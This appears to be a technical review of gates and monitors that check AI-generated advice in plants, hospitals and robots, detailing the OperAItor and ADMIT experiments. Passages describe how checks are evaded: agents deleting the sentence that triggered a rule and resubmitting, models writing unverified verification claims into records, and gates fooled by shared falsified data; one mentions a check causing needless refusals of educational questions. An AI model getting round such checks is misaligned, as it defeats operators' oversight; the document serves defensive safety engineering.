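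Intermittent advice is also hard to interpret. Under the learned policy, a participant might have taken the absence of advice as a sign that the first answer was good, which by the earlier calculation would have been wrong about one time in five. One drone simulator limits the disruption by adapting only when its model of the user's state is highly confident, and by changing only parts of the display that the operator has no reason to watch. This makes changes less confusing, but the simulator does nothing in doubtful cases, and the display restriction is hard to apply to recommendations, which users usually do need to watch.

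### Privacy and the alternative of help on request

Conklin and colleagues object that body sensors are invasive and fragile, need consent and hygiene, and require recalibration whenever a new crew takes over the watch. Using the submarine's own data avoids these problems. Monitoring past decisions also avoids body sensors, but a record of how often each employee errs or copies bad advice may be as sensitive as a heart rate, because a manager could use it in an appraisal. Designers can reduce that risk by withholding individual readings from managers and deleting them after the shift, although this makes it harder to investigate why a gate closed.

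Some professionals would welcome monitoring. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) imagined AI that would check their condition before dangerous work. One already assessed his own focus before handling nuclear materials. Another proposed a system that would warn him if his heart rate had been unusually high for two days. Because the warning would go to the scientist himself, his proposal is weak evidence that people would accept a system that reported them to someone else or withheld advice without asking.

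Studies that found gains from well-timed advice tested crowd workers and quiz participants, who had no professional knowledge to draw on and faced no serious consequences. Research with professionals has so far favoured a different approach. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), aviation experts examined ways to help pilots choose another airport when a flight has to divert. The results favoured tools that pilots can use as needed while working towards a decision, with any recommendation near the end. Pilots then control the timing themselves, so there is no need to infer their mental state from their pulse.

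Help on request fails when people don't realise they need it. Liu and colleagues cite survey research in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations, and many had already misunderstood the question by the time help appeared. Pilots may judge their own needs better than survey respondents do, but fatigue and overload could impair their judgement. A system could give most help only on request and still interrupt with a few urgent warnings, without needing to estimate the pilot's state.

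## Turning monitor readings into a decision to open or close

In general, the gate should open and release advice when the expected loss from deciding with the advice is lower than from deciding without it. That depends on how well the operators manage alone as well as on the monitor readings, so the same 30% chance of a process upset could justify withholding advice in one control room and releasing it in another.

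### Chow's rule and the unaided person

The simplest version assigns a cost of 0 to right advice, 1 to wrong advice and a fixed amount c to withholding it. If the advice has probability p of being right, releasing it costs 1 − p on average. That is less than c when

p > 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, the gate should release advice only if its probability of being right is greater than 1 − c, where c is how bad withholding advice is relative to making an error. If withholding advice is a fifth as bad as an error, c is 0.2, and the gate should release only advice that is more than 80% likely to be right.

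The gate's decision depends only on which side of the limit p is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with c at 0.2 the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if p is known exactly, which is impossible in practice, but errors in p matter mainly for cases close to the limit.

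A fixed c is a bigger problem because, as Madras and colleagues objected, someone still has to decide. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which c varies from case to case. If an unaided person is right with probability q, and all errors cost the same, then c is 1 − q and the rule becomes

p > q

Chow's test accepts advice only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for withholding the advice and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. Advice that is right 60% of the time therefore fails when c is 0.2. The same advice passes if the operator would be right only 50% of the time alone, because withholding it then has an expected penalty of 0.5.

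Working alone may also take longer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes a penalty for consulting an expert, so a consultation is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty. Closing a gate can carry a similar penalty. If the operator's extra time is a tenth as bad as an error, the gate should release advice when p > q − 0.1.

Errors can also differ in severity. Suppose unaided operators are wrong in half of all upsets, usually because they wait too long, and each error costs $20,000. The advice is wrong in 40% of upsets, but its errors tend to involve opening the wrong valve and cost $50,000 each. The expected cost per upset is then $10,000 without advice and $20,000 with it, so the gate should close even though the advice is right more often.

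### A worked example

Suppose a process is normal 90% of the time and upset 10% of the time. Advice is right in 95% of normal cases and 60% of upsets. A monitor closes the gate in 90% of upsets and, wrongly, in 5% of normal cases. In 20,000 cases, this gives:

| Process | Gate | Cases | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Open | 17,100 | 855 |
| Normal | Closed | 900 | 45 |
| Upset | Open | 200 | 80 |
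| Upset | Closed | 1,800 | 720 |

Without a gate, 1,700 of the 20,000 recommendations (8.5%) are wrong. The gate releases 17,300 of them, a coverage of 86.5%, and 935 of those (5.4%) are wrong. Of the 2,700 it withholds, 1,935 (about 72%) would have been right, because a third of the closures happen in normal running and the advice is right more often than not even in an upset.

Whether the gate improves decisions depends on how well operators decide without advice. If operators follow all released advice and, when working alone, are right in 90% of normal cases but only 50% of upsets, the overall error rate is 9.6%, which is worse than having no gate. Even if they were always right when working alone in normal running, it would be 9.2%. If they are instead right in 90% of normal cases and 80% of upsets, the error rate falls to 6.9%. With the same 90% accuracy in normal cases, the gate breaks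 even when they are right in 62.5% of upsets. This is slightly above the advice's 60% accuracy in upsets because the gains there must also offset the loss of sound advice withheld in normal running.

The same figures give a limit for the monitor. Let u be the probability of an upset, given the readings. For operators who are right in 90% of normal cases and 80% of upsets:

error with advice = 0.05 + 0.35u

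error without advice = 0.10 + 0.10u

The advice and the operators are right equally often when the probability of an upset, u, is 0.2, so the gate should close when u is above that. For operators who are right in only 50% of upsets, the gate should stay open at any u, because the advice is right more often than they are in both normal operation and upsets.

The example so far assumes that the upsets the monitor misses are typical, but they may be unusual ones that the recommender also handles poorly. If advice is right in only 20% of the missed upsets, the error rate of released advice rises from 5.4% to 5.9%. If advice is still right in 60% of upsets overall, it must be right in 64% of the ones the monitor catches, so the advice the gate withholds during upsets would be better than the advice it releases during them.

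*OperAItor* shows that the value of advice depends on what would happen without it. Its language models act directly on a simulated plant, and 18 of its 20 fault scenarios end in a plant stop if nothing intervenes. Unchecked actions from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, reduced the number of stops to 13. Fixed-rule checks cut this to 7, but using a language model as the judge raised it to 15, which was worse than having no check. A skilled operator would probably do better than a plant left alone, so these figures do not show that unchecked advice is better than none in a staffed control room.

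A monitor's detection score can be misleading. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. A simple count of the batches of actions the robot had gone through separated failures from successes perfectly, presumably because failed attempts run longer. That count would be little help in deciding when to step in.

### Combining several monitors

A gate with several monitors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each monitor detects 90% of upsets and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, and the monitors' errors are independent.

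| Gate closes when | Normal cases wrongly closed | Upsets missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor raises an alarm | 5% | 10% |
| Any of three does | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three do | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Two-out-of-three voting gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems than a single monitor, but only if all three monitors can detect the same problem, as three pressure sensors can. If one monitor checks the sensors, another the process mode and a third novelty, a biased sensor may trigger only the first, and the other two would outvote it. Monitors that check different conditions therefore each need to be able to close the gate on their own.

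Each additional monitor with a veto makes the gate close wrongly more often. Five monitors like these would wrongly close it in 23% of normal cases, and ten would do so in 40%. To keep the total at 5% with ten monitors, each could raise false alarms in only about 0.5% of normal cases. That would require looser limits, so each monitor would miss more upsets.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied three monitors in sequence to a system that uses camera images to help land aircraft. Their combined safety gain nearly matched the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly caught different hazards. Each added monitor also made the system available less often, and false alarms offset much of the improvement.

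*ReAP* (2026) compares two ways of combining two monitors of robot failure, which are requiring alarms from both and accepting an alarm from either. With one robot-control model, requiring both caught 41 of 75 failures and gave 6 false alarms, while accepting either caught 62 and gave 21. With another model, accepting either instead of requiring both raised the number of failures caught from 38 to 51 of 60, and false alarms only from 1 to 3. Accepting either is better for the first model if a missed failure is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the second if it is more than about 0.15 times as bad.

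A weighted score lets a good reading offset a bad one. If data validity scores 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while process mode and familiarity each score 1, the average is 0.7. That would pass a limit of 0.65 although the data are almost certainly wrong. Weighted scores suit several weak signs of the same fault, but not separate conditions that must all hold, which is why *ADMITBench* gives no overall score to a proposal that fails any of its hard gates. *TRW* (2026), a design for checking an AI model's claims before anyone acts on them, also rules out offsetting by using the most restrictive decision that applies, on a range from "block" to "clear".

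### Hysteresis, dwell time and confirmation

A reading near its limit can make a gate open and close repeatedly. Designers have three main remedies, each of which delays a change of state.

One way to reduce flicker between states is hysteresis, which sets the threshold for recovering higher than the threshold for dropping. TCAS II uses it for height, and *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) applies it to a health score for software agents. The state drops from "safe" to "watch" at 85 and recovers at 88, then drops to "alert" below 70 and recovers at 73. Below 50 the agent stops, and a person must confirm the restart. The gap between thresholds delays recovery, by three hours if the gap is three points and the score rises one point an hour. The gap also has to be wider than the score's ordinary noise, or the flicker will continue.

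A *minimum dwell time* keeps the gate in its new state for a fixed period after each change. With a dwell time of 10 minutes, 20 brief false closures a day would block advice for 200 minutes, or 14% of the day. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) delays only relaxations, so restrictions take effect at once. That makes sense if bad advice is worse than none, but it is a poor choice for operators who cope badly alone, since every false closure leaves them without help for longer.

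Some systems can avoid a fixed wait. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. After a recovery, the trusted controller hands back control when

V ≤ α × c

V measures how far the robot is from steady tracking, c marks the edge of a region in which it is certain to settle, and α is a fraction below 1 that provides hysteresis. Inside that region the robot remains stable however often control switches, so no dwell time is needed. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the robot, and designers of AI advisers for plants and hospitals rarely have a comparable model of their own systems. They can still base reopening on measured recovery instead of a timer.

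*Confirmation*, which requires k consecutive readings to exceed the limit, adds a delay of k − 1 sampling intervals. The three-sample rule in *OperAItor* is an example. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which studies alarms for business processes, recommends choosing k and the limit together because both affect how often the alarm sounds.

Hospital alarms show the trade-off. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to estimate how often a low-oxygen alarm would sound. The alarm sounds only if oxygen saturation stays below the limit for the whole delay. The table gives the estimated number of alarms per patient per day.

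| Delay | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 40 seconds | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

At a limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of alarms. Lowering the limit from 87% to 85% removes about 60% of alarms at any of these delays.

Some of the lost alarms may have been useful. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calls its estimates of this type "hypothetical maximums" because its records cannot show which patients would have deteriorated further. Evidence about false alarms is more informative. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay by 67%.

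The acceptable delay depends on how soon intervention stops being useful. In *RESCUE*, the chance to rescue a failing robot often ended early. With one control model, an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of the failures that were initially recoverable, and waiting to confirm the alarm would increase that share.

### When a monitor stops working

Designers must also decide what happens when a monitor gives no valid reading. A *fail-open* gate continues to release advice, and a *fail-closed* gate withholds it. The expected-cost rule applies here too. In the worked example, where operators are right in 80% of upsets, the gate should close when an upset is more than 20% likely. If the monitor's failure is unrelated to the state of the process, the chance of an upset remains 10%, so the gate should fail open.

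But whatever disables a monitor may also upset the process. A power dip, for example, could knock out both a sensor and a pump. If 40% of monitor failures happened during upsets, advice would be wrong 19% of the time and unaided operators would be wrong 14% of the time, so the gate should fail closed. Designers therefore need to know how often monitors fail and what share of those failures happen during upsets.

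Failing closed when a monitor is out of service reduces coverage. If ten monitors are each out 1% of the time, independently, a gate that closes whenever any one is out withholds advice almost 10% of the time. Failing open keeps the advice available, but users may assume that someone has checked it.

A gate can also fail open when a monitor stops working. If the gate closes when it counts two warnings, a broken monitor that sends none looks the same as a working one that has detected no problems. *ADMITBench* avoids a similar mistake by treating an empty set of checks as a configuration error instead of scoring it zero. Monitors can send a regular "working" signal so that the gate can handle a missing signal differently from an absence of warnings.

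Choosing whether to open or close is easier in a Simplex system because it has backup controllers. When none of them can guarantee recovery from the proposed command, Jäger and colleagues' system switches to the last one that could. An advisory gate without such a backup can fail closed safely only if the operator can manage without advice.

### Limits that change with context, and who sets them

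One fixed limit rarely suits every decision. Under *TRW*'s rules, an observation used to justify an irreversible action may be no more than 30 minutes old. Sending a rescue boat also requires a commander's authority, but a reversible probe does not.

The context may be uncertain. The delivery robot's safe limits depend on how sharply its path bends. If several degrees of bend are possible during a recovery, Jäger and colleagues accept only states safe for all of them. If a plant gate could not distinguish start-up from steady running, it could likewise release only advice acceptable in both.

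Limits can also vary between patients. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found that 10% of patients accounted for more than half of all alarms at every setting, and gave this as a reason to personalise limits. The risk is that staff loosen the limit for a patient whose worsening condition is causing the frequent alarms.

The right balance between false and missed closures depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which must rarely interrupt a mission without cause, with lift doors, which must almost never miss a person in the way. A lift that stops needlessly does little harm, since people can usually take the stairs. Engineers can measure how often a monitor makes each error, but managers have to decide how much lost output they will accept to prevent one bad decision.

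*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* turns that choice into an explicit setting. Raising it gives the AI less influence when conditions are uncertain, unstable or potentially costly, without any change to the model. The gate is also graded instead of simply open or closed:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

Here α ranges from 0 to 1, and the reference comes from an independently validated process. Blending works for quantities, such as the size of an investment, but not for a choice between two valves.

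The paper compared six rules for setting α in simulated financial markets. A simple rule that pulled decisions towards the reference narrowly did best when the AI was persistently poor. A policy that planned several steps ahead did best when the AI was unstable, improving or good. But the comparison scored every rule on the objective this policy was designed to maximise, which gave the policy an advantage.

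Past data can help set limits. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices, sends an alert when its confidence is above 0.70 and suppresses it below 0.20. In between, it asks the user up to five questions. Its developers chose these values from simulations on past migraine data and checked them in a 60-day pilot. Alert limits between 0.65 and 0.75 gave similar false-alarm rates.

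But alarm limits may not transfer to new conditions. In *RESCUE*, a monitor set to raise false alarms 5% of the time in validation did so 26.5% of the time in use. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. Detectors that ranked well on one tended to rank well on the other, but their alarm rates did not carry over. A simulator can therefore help engineers choose a monitor, but they need data from their own plant to set its limit.

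## Checking each recommendation against the current state

In many states one action is safe and another is dangerous, so a gate often has to check the recommended action as well as the plant's current state.

The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* has a drum that holds liquid from the top of its distillation column. Lowering the drum's level set-point is an ordinary adjustment when the drum is sound. In one test, a language model lowered the set-point while the drum was leaking, so the controller drew off even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if nobody intervened. In another run with the same leak, the software reduced the plant's feed and raised the temperature target at the top of the column, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. A gate that either closed on every drum leak or ignored the leak could not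 have blocked the first response while allowing the second.

The same problem arises in medicine. Loperamide is a common treatment for diarrhoea, but doctors should not give it to a patient who also has a fever. *MDIA* (2026), a diagnostic system built from several language models, checks each drug against the patient's state before writing text such as a patient leaflet. If asked to translate instructions that combine loperamide with paracetamol for a fever of 38.5°C, the system should refuse or add a warning. Extending the check to every type of task lowered the system's score by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50 cases, because it began to refuse educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. The sample is small, but the result suggests limiting such checks to proposals that someone might carry out.

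A recommendation needs checking even when the diagnosis behind it is correct. *ADMITBench* points out that a model may correctly identify a loss of reactor cooling and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late.

### The action record

ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), the framework behind *ADMITBench*, requires the model to submit its proposal as a structured *action record* that fixed rules can test. The record contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the system's authority and the model's confidence. It also covers whether the action is reversible and how to recover if it goes wrong.

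*OperAItor* applies ADMIT's checks live, between a language model and the simulated plant. Each proposal may contain up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump, changing the feed rate or moving a set-point. The developers specified the evidence, authority, operating mode and procedural steps that each type of command needs. For instance, opening the reactor's blowdown valve requires pressure evidence and a recovery plan.

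| Check | What the gate tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record integrity | The record is complete and its references are valid | A request to bypass a protective interlock, which is not a permitted command |
| T1, evidence | The cited evidence is in a trusted ledger and is the kind this command needs | Emergency cooling requested without the required evidence |
| T2, hazard | The record identifies the relevant hazard | A pressure change whose record mentions no pressure hazard |
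| T3, operational admissibility | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility all allow the action | A set-point change with a procedural step missing |
| T4, consequences | A 30-minute simulation stays within limits and keeps enough safety margin | A plan that would empty the drum within half an hour |

T0 to T3 need no model of how the plant behaves. When a check fails, the gate sends the language model the reason and a suggested fix, and the model may submit up to four proposals per decision. If none passes, the plant receives no new command, and its ordinary controllers and interlocks keep working.

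*ADMITBench* also treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions. When the evidence is doubtful, a model can therefore pass by proposing that someone check a gauge. Without these options, the gate would penalise caution and reward a model for always proposing a change.

### Evidence from a trusted ledger

At T1, the gate looks up the cited evidence in a ledger of current measurements, fault statistics, alarms, interlock and pump states, and recent trends. Each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so later tampering would be detectable. The gate also accepts facts about the plant's layout as evidence, but not a language model's diagnosis, however confidently worded, so a model cannot support a recommendation with an invented reading or its own guess.

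Other designs use different trusted sources. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) validates a model's actions against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system for pharmacists that combines a knowledge base with a language model and flags missing patient data instead of guessing a verdict. The paper reports a 13.4% improvement over conventional rule-based software on the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

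A ledger can confirm where a reading came from but not whether it is correct, so a proposal that cites a biased pressure reading can still pass T1. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested a gate in a simulated distribution grid. The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests when it relied on the same falsified data as the adviser, and 3.1% when it also used independent meter readings.

### The 30-minute projection

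T4 runs two simulations from the present state, one with the proposed action and one with no new action. For each variable with an upper protective limit, it calculates a safety margin:

margin = (limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. (For a lower limit, the signs reverse.) T4 then takes the smallest margin that any variable reaches during the 30 minutes. It rejects a plan that would cross a protective limit, and also a plan for which

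smallest margin with the plan < smallest margin with no action − 0.2

Reactor pressure is normally 3.0 bar, and an interlock acts at 4.0 bar. Suppose that pressure would peak at 3.4 bar with no action, which leaves a margin of 0.6, and that no other variable is closer to its limit. The plan must then keep a margin of at least 0.4, so pressure can peak at no more than 3.6 bar. T4 would reject a plan that peaked at 3.7 bar, even though the pressure would never reach the interlock.

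Because the rule compares only the smallest margins, it can miss a large drop in another margin. Suppose the drum level will fall to a margin of 0.3 whatever anyone does. A plan that raises reactor pressure from 3.0 to 3.7 bar reduces the pressure margin from 1 to 0.3. The plan passes because the smallest margin is still 0.3, but it leaves the plant close to two limits instead of one.

The ban on crossing a limit can be too strict, like the power-grid rule that rejected partial solutions. T4 would reject an action that delayed a plant stop from ten minutes away to 25, although the extra time might let someone repair a pump. *OperAItor* also includes a separate set-up that uses a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant, to look for a full recovery first. If it finds none, it can apply the best partial remedy, provided the simulation shows that this is better than doing nothing. *Hierarchical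 Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) instead replaces a rejected action. If an action would overload a line, the software searches a small set of alternatives for a safe one that changes as few controls as possible.

A 30-minute projection can also be too short for a slow fault. In a test with a restricted hydrogen vent, unchecked GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure set-point. The plant survived the fault, but the drum ran low and the plant stopped about 50 minutes after the vent recovered. A 30-minute projection made before the recovery would not have reached that stop. The digital-twin set-up has the same horizon and avoided a stop in this scenario, so a short projection can help avoid slow-developing problems but cannot rule them out. *ADMITBench* requires the plant's engineers or the evaluator to fix the horizon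 in advance so that the model under test cannot shorten it to exclude delayed harm.

### One set-point change in three modes

Suppose a model proposes lowering the reactor's pressure set-point from 3.0 to 2.7 bar, which is within the permitted range. The effect of this change and its chance of passing the check depend on the plant's current state.

| State | Mode | True pressure the controller aims for | Result of the checks |
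|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Normal | 2.7 bar | Passes if the record is complete and other margins hold |
| Pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low | Upset | 3.9 bar, instead of 4.2 | T3 should fail until someone verifies the pressure |
| The plant has stopped | Emergency | None, as the interlocks have taken over | T3 fails |

In normal mode, the controller opens the hydrogen vent until the pressure falls to the new target. T3 requires the record to show that the control loop is in automatic operation and that its measurement is verified.

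In upset mode, the change may be more useful than before. Because the sensor is wrong, the controller would push the true pressure toward 4.2 bar with the old target, which is above the interlock limit, and toward 3.9 bar with the new one, which is just below it. But the procedure requires a verified measurement, and this one is wrong. The check would correctly block the change if the model had relied on the sensor, but it would also block it if the model had identified the fault and was compensating for it.

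The gate also needs evidence that verification has happened. A control system can detect whether a loop is in automatic operation, but usually not whether a technician has checked a transmitter. In *OperAItor*, many rejections were for missing or misordered procedural steps, and the model could correct the record and resubmit the same commands. If the only evidence of a check is a line in the model's own record, the model may add that line without the check having been done, so a second sensor or a person should supply the entry.

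The main experiment could not test the emergency-mode ban on set-point changes, because each run ended when the plant stopped.

### The OperAItor experiment

The developers built 20 scenarios from ten faults, such as failed pumps, a biased sensor and lost condenser cooling. Ten scenarios had one fault and the others had two or three. With no agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

They then compared five set-ups. In the simplest, the plant received the model's first correctly formatted proposal. The other four respectively added a language-model judge, the digital twin, T0–T3 and T0–T4. GPT-5 nano ran under two schedules. The first let it make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted, and the second let it decide once per fault, then again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. Three open models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, used only the second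 schedule. There were 500 runs, 20 for each number in the table.

| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The T0–T3 checks made a large difference to Llama, the smallest of the open models, and to GPT-5 nano when it made repeated decisions. Elsewhere the differences were two stops or fewer, and with Qwen3 the checks added a stop. These differences may have been small partly because there was little room for improvement. Most set-ups failed in the same seven scenarios, four with lost condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. A model that handled the other 13 without the checks would still have seven stops with them.

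Adding T4 to the other checks reduced the number of stops in only one row, Qwen3, and increased it in three. This is surprising because the simulation was an exact copy of the plant. It probably happened partly because T4 can only reject recommendations. It may block a partial remedy and leave the plant with no new command, which usually leads to a stop in these scenarios.

The dollar scores, which range from $70,000 to $265,000 saved, add little information beyond the number of stops, because the developers set the cost of each stop at $20,000 and stops account for about 90% of the loss without agents.

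### Why Llama improved

Much of the improvement with Llama seems to have a cause other than the gate blocking bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, unchecked Llama issued no commands, but with T0–T3 it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes of the fault. Those four scenarios probably account for four of the six stops avoided.

A gate that only blocks proposals cannot make a model act when it otherwise would not. The gain must have come from another part of the set-up, such as the need to fill in an action record or the feedback after a rejection. The ADMIT set-ups also used a language model to plan the response, while the other set-ups could use a different planner. The developers acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. A useful further test would keep the same planner and action record but let every proposal through.

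The record also increases the amount of text the model processes. Over 20 scenarios with GPT-5 nano, the total rose from about 0.9 million tokens (word fragments) without checks to 4.8 million with T0–T3. Longer deliberation without a gate might therefore provide some of the same benefit.

### Language models as judges

The judge in *OperAItor* was a second call to the model that had made the proposal. It received the plant's readings, the diagnosis and written criteria, such as whether the action addressed the suspected fault and avoided moving the plant towards a protective limit. It ran no simulation. The judge reduced stops by one for GPT-5 nano on the second schedule, did not change the number for Qwen3 or Mistral, and added two stops in each of the other two rows. Under repeated decisions, it approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have prevented them.

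A model may also judge badly even when it has the relevant facts. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested safety checks for mental-health chatbots, one of which requires some replies to include a crisis helpline. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only to report the facts in each reply, it found the resource in 54 of those 55. They therefore use the model to extract facts and apply fixed rules written by two clinicians to reach the verdict. In a plant, a language model could similarly check a shift log for mentions of a sensor replacement, and a fixed rule could determine how a replacement affects the gate.

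### How much the experiment can show

Each number in the table comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The four models are small, and stronger ones might make different mistakes.

*OperAItor* is not an independent test of ADMIT, because its two authors, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz, also co-wrote *ADMITBench* with two others. *OperAItor* does report results that count against the checks, including Qwen3's extra stop, and its code and run records are public.

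No operator took part, so the benefit of the same gate to a staffed control room could be smaller.

The perfect simulation seriously limits the results for T4 and the digital twin. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured the effects of errors in the model. Rafy's gate simulates each proposed command on a small model power grid before releasing it. In 500 trials, a random generator produced 421 unsafe commands, all correctly formatted. A format check released all of them, and the simulation released none. This result shows only that the program worked as written, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe.

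He then introduced errors. When the loads differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. Overestimating a line's capacity lets more unsafe commands through because it shifts every decision about that line in the same direction, while random errors in load partly cancel out. The commands came from a random generator, so these rates do not predict how often a language model would get an unsafe command past the gate.

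### Decision time

*OperAItor* paused the simulated plant while the model and the checks ran, so slow decisions did not affect the simulation. The developers still recorded how long each decision took.

| Mean seconds per decision | No check | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
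| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

The fastest scenario is a failed reflux pump, which stops the plant 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) after the fault. Qwen3 with T0–T4 took 398 seconds on average, which would leave 16 seconds if the fault were noticed at once. In the earlier detection test, the monitor needed two minutes to confirm this fault. That leaves 294 seconds, and four of the combinations in the table take longer on average. In a running plant, these combinations would often have started the standby pump after the plant had stopped.

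Three other scenarios combine lost condenser cooling with a failed reflux pump and stop the plant nine to ten minutes after the first fault. The biased pressure sensor takes more than three hours to stop the plant, so even the slowest set-up would have time for many decisions.

Faster computers would reduce the delay, since the three open models ran locally and took between 22 and 115 seconds per call. But with GPT-5 nano and the digital twin, most of the delay came from simulation, which took 117 of the 147 minutes of total decision time. Designers could limit the projection to slow faults and use only T0–T3 for fast ones. They could also approve a few urgent actions in advance, such as starting a standby pump when the duty pump fails. A conventional automatic rule could handle that case without a language model.

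A slow decision can also leave the projection out of date, so the gate would need to repeat its quick checks just before releasing the advice.

### The offline test of bad proposals

The developers also tested how many inadmissible proposals the gate catches, which the number of plant stops does not show. In each of the 20 scenarios, they submitted one predefined inadmissible proposal at the moment the monitor confirmed the fault. The gate blocked 12 of them.

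T0 blocked four attempts to bypass a protective function, T1 blocked six requests for blowdown or emergency cooling that lacked the required evidence, and T3 blocked two set-point changes that lacked procedural steps. T2 and T4 blocked none. The developers do not describe the other eight proposals or explain why the gate did not block them. If all eight were inadmissible, the gate missed 40% of the 20 proposals the developers had designed for the test. They caution that the test illustrates how the checks work and does not estimate how safely the gate would handle other proposals.

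The tests also included good proposals from a reference policy with access to the simulation. The policy chose the permitted action with the largest projected safety margin, and its records passed in all 20 cases. In the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action kept the plant within its limits, so the policy escalated the problem instead. The gate therefore did not reject well-prepared records in this test. Language models prepare records less reliably, and many of their proposals failed because of faults in the record.

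### An independent test in radiology

The closest independent comparison is a hospital study, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which tested checks on six language-model agents that wrote to simulated patient records. The agents summarised findings, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. The 48 invented cases were in German, and 43 also had a version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

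Each agent worked in three setups: with ordinary access permissions, with 11 added rules, and with those rules plus a language-model checker. The rules resemble T1 and T3. For example, they test whether a cited report exists, is the current version and belongs to the right examination. The checker compares each proposed entry with the source documents. A high-severity error is one that could immediately affect patient care.

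| Checks | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together the checks removed about a third of the serious errors. The rules alone reduced the rate of serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The checker reduced the rate by a further 3.5 points, and this effect is better supported (0.7 to 6.3). These estimates pool all six agents because the effect on any one of them was too small to measure reliably.

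The checker did better than the judges in *OperAItor*, perhaps because it had an easier task. Language models tend to be better at comparing a sentence with a document than at predicting how a distillation column will respond to a valve adjustment. In five of the six agents, the checker was also a different model from the one that wrote the entry. In the two agents tested with a more capable checker, errors did not fall further.

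About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the agents could revise and resubmit, so the share of tasks completed correctly did not detectably fall. The delay from resubmitting would matter more to an operator with three minutes to respond.

In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a serious error remained, sometimes because the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest. A gate should therefore recheck the whole revised proposal and limit the number of attempts.

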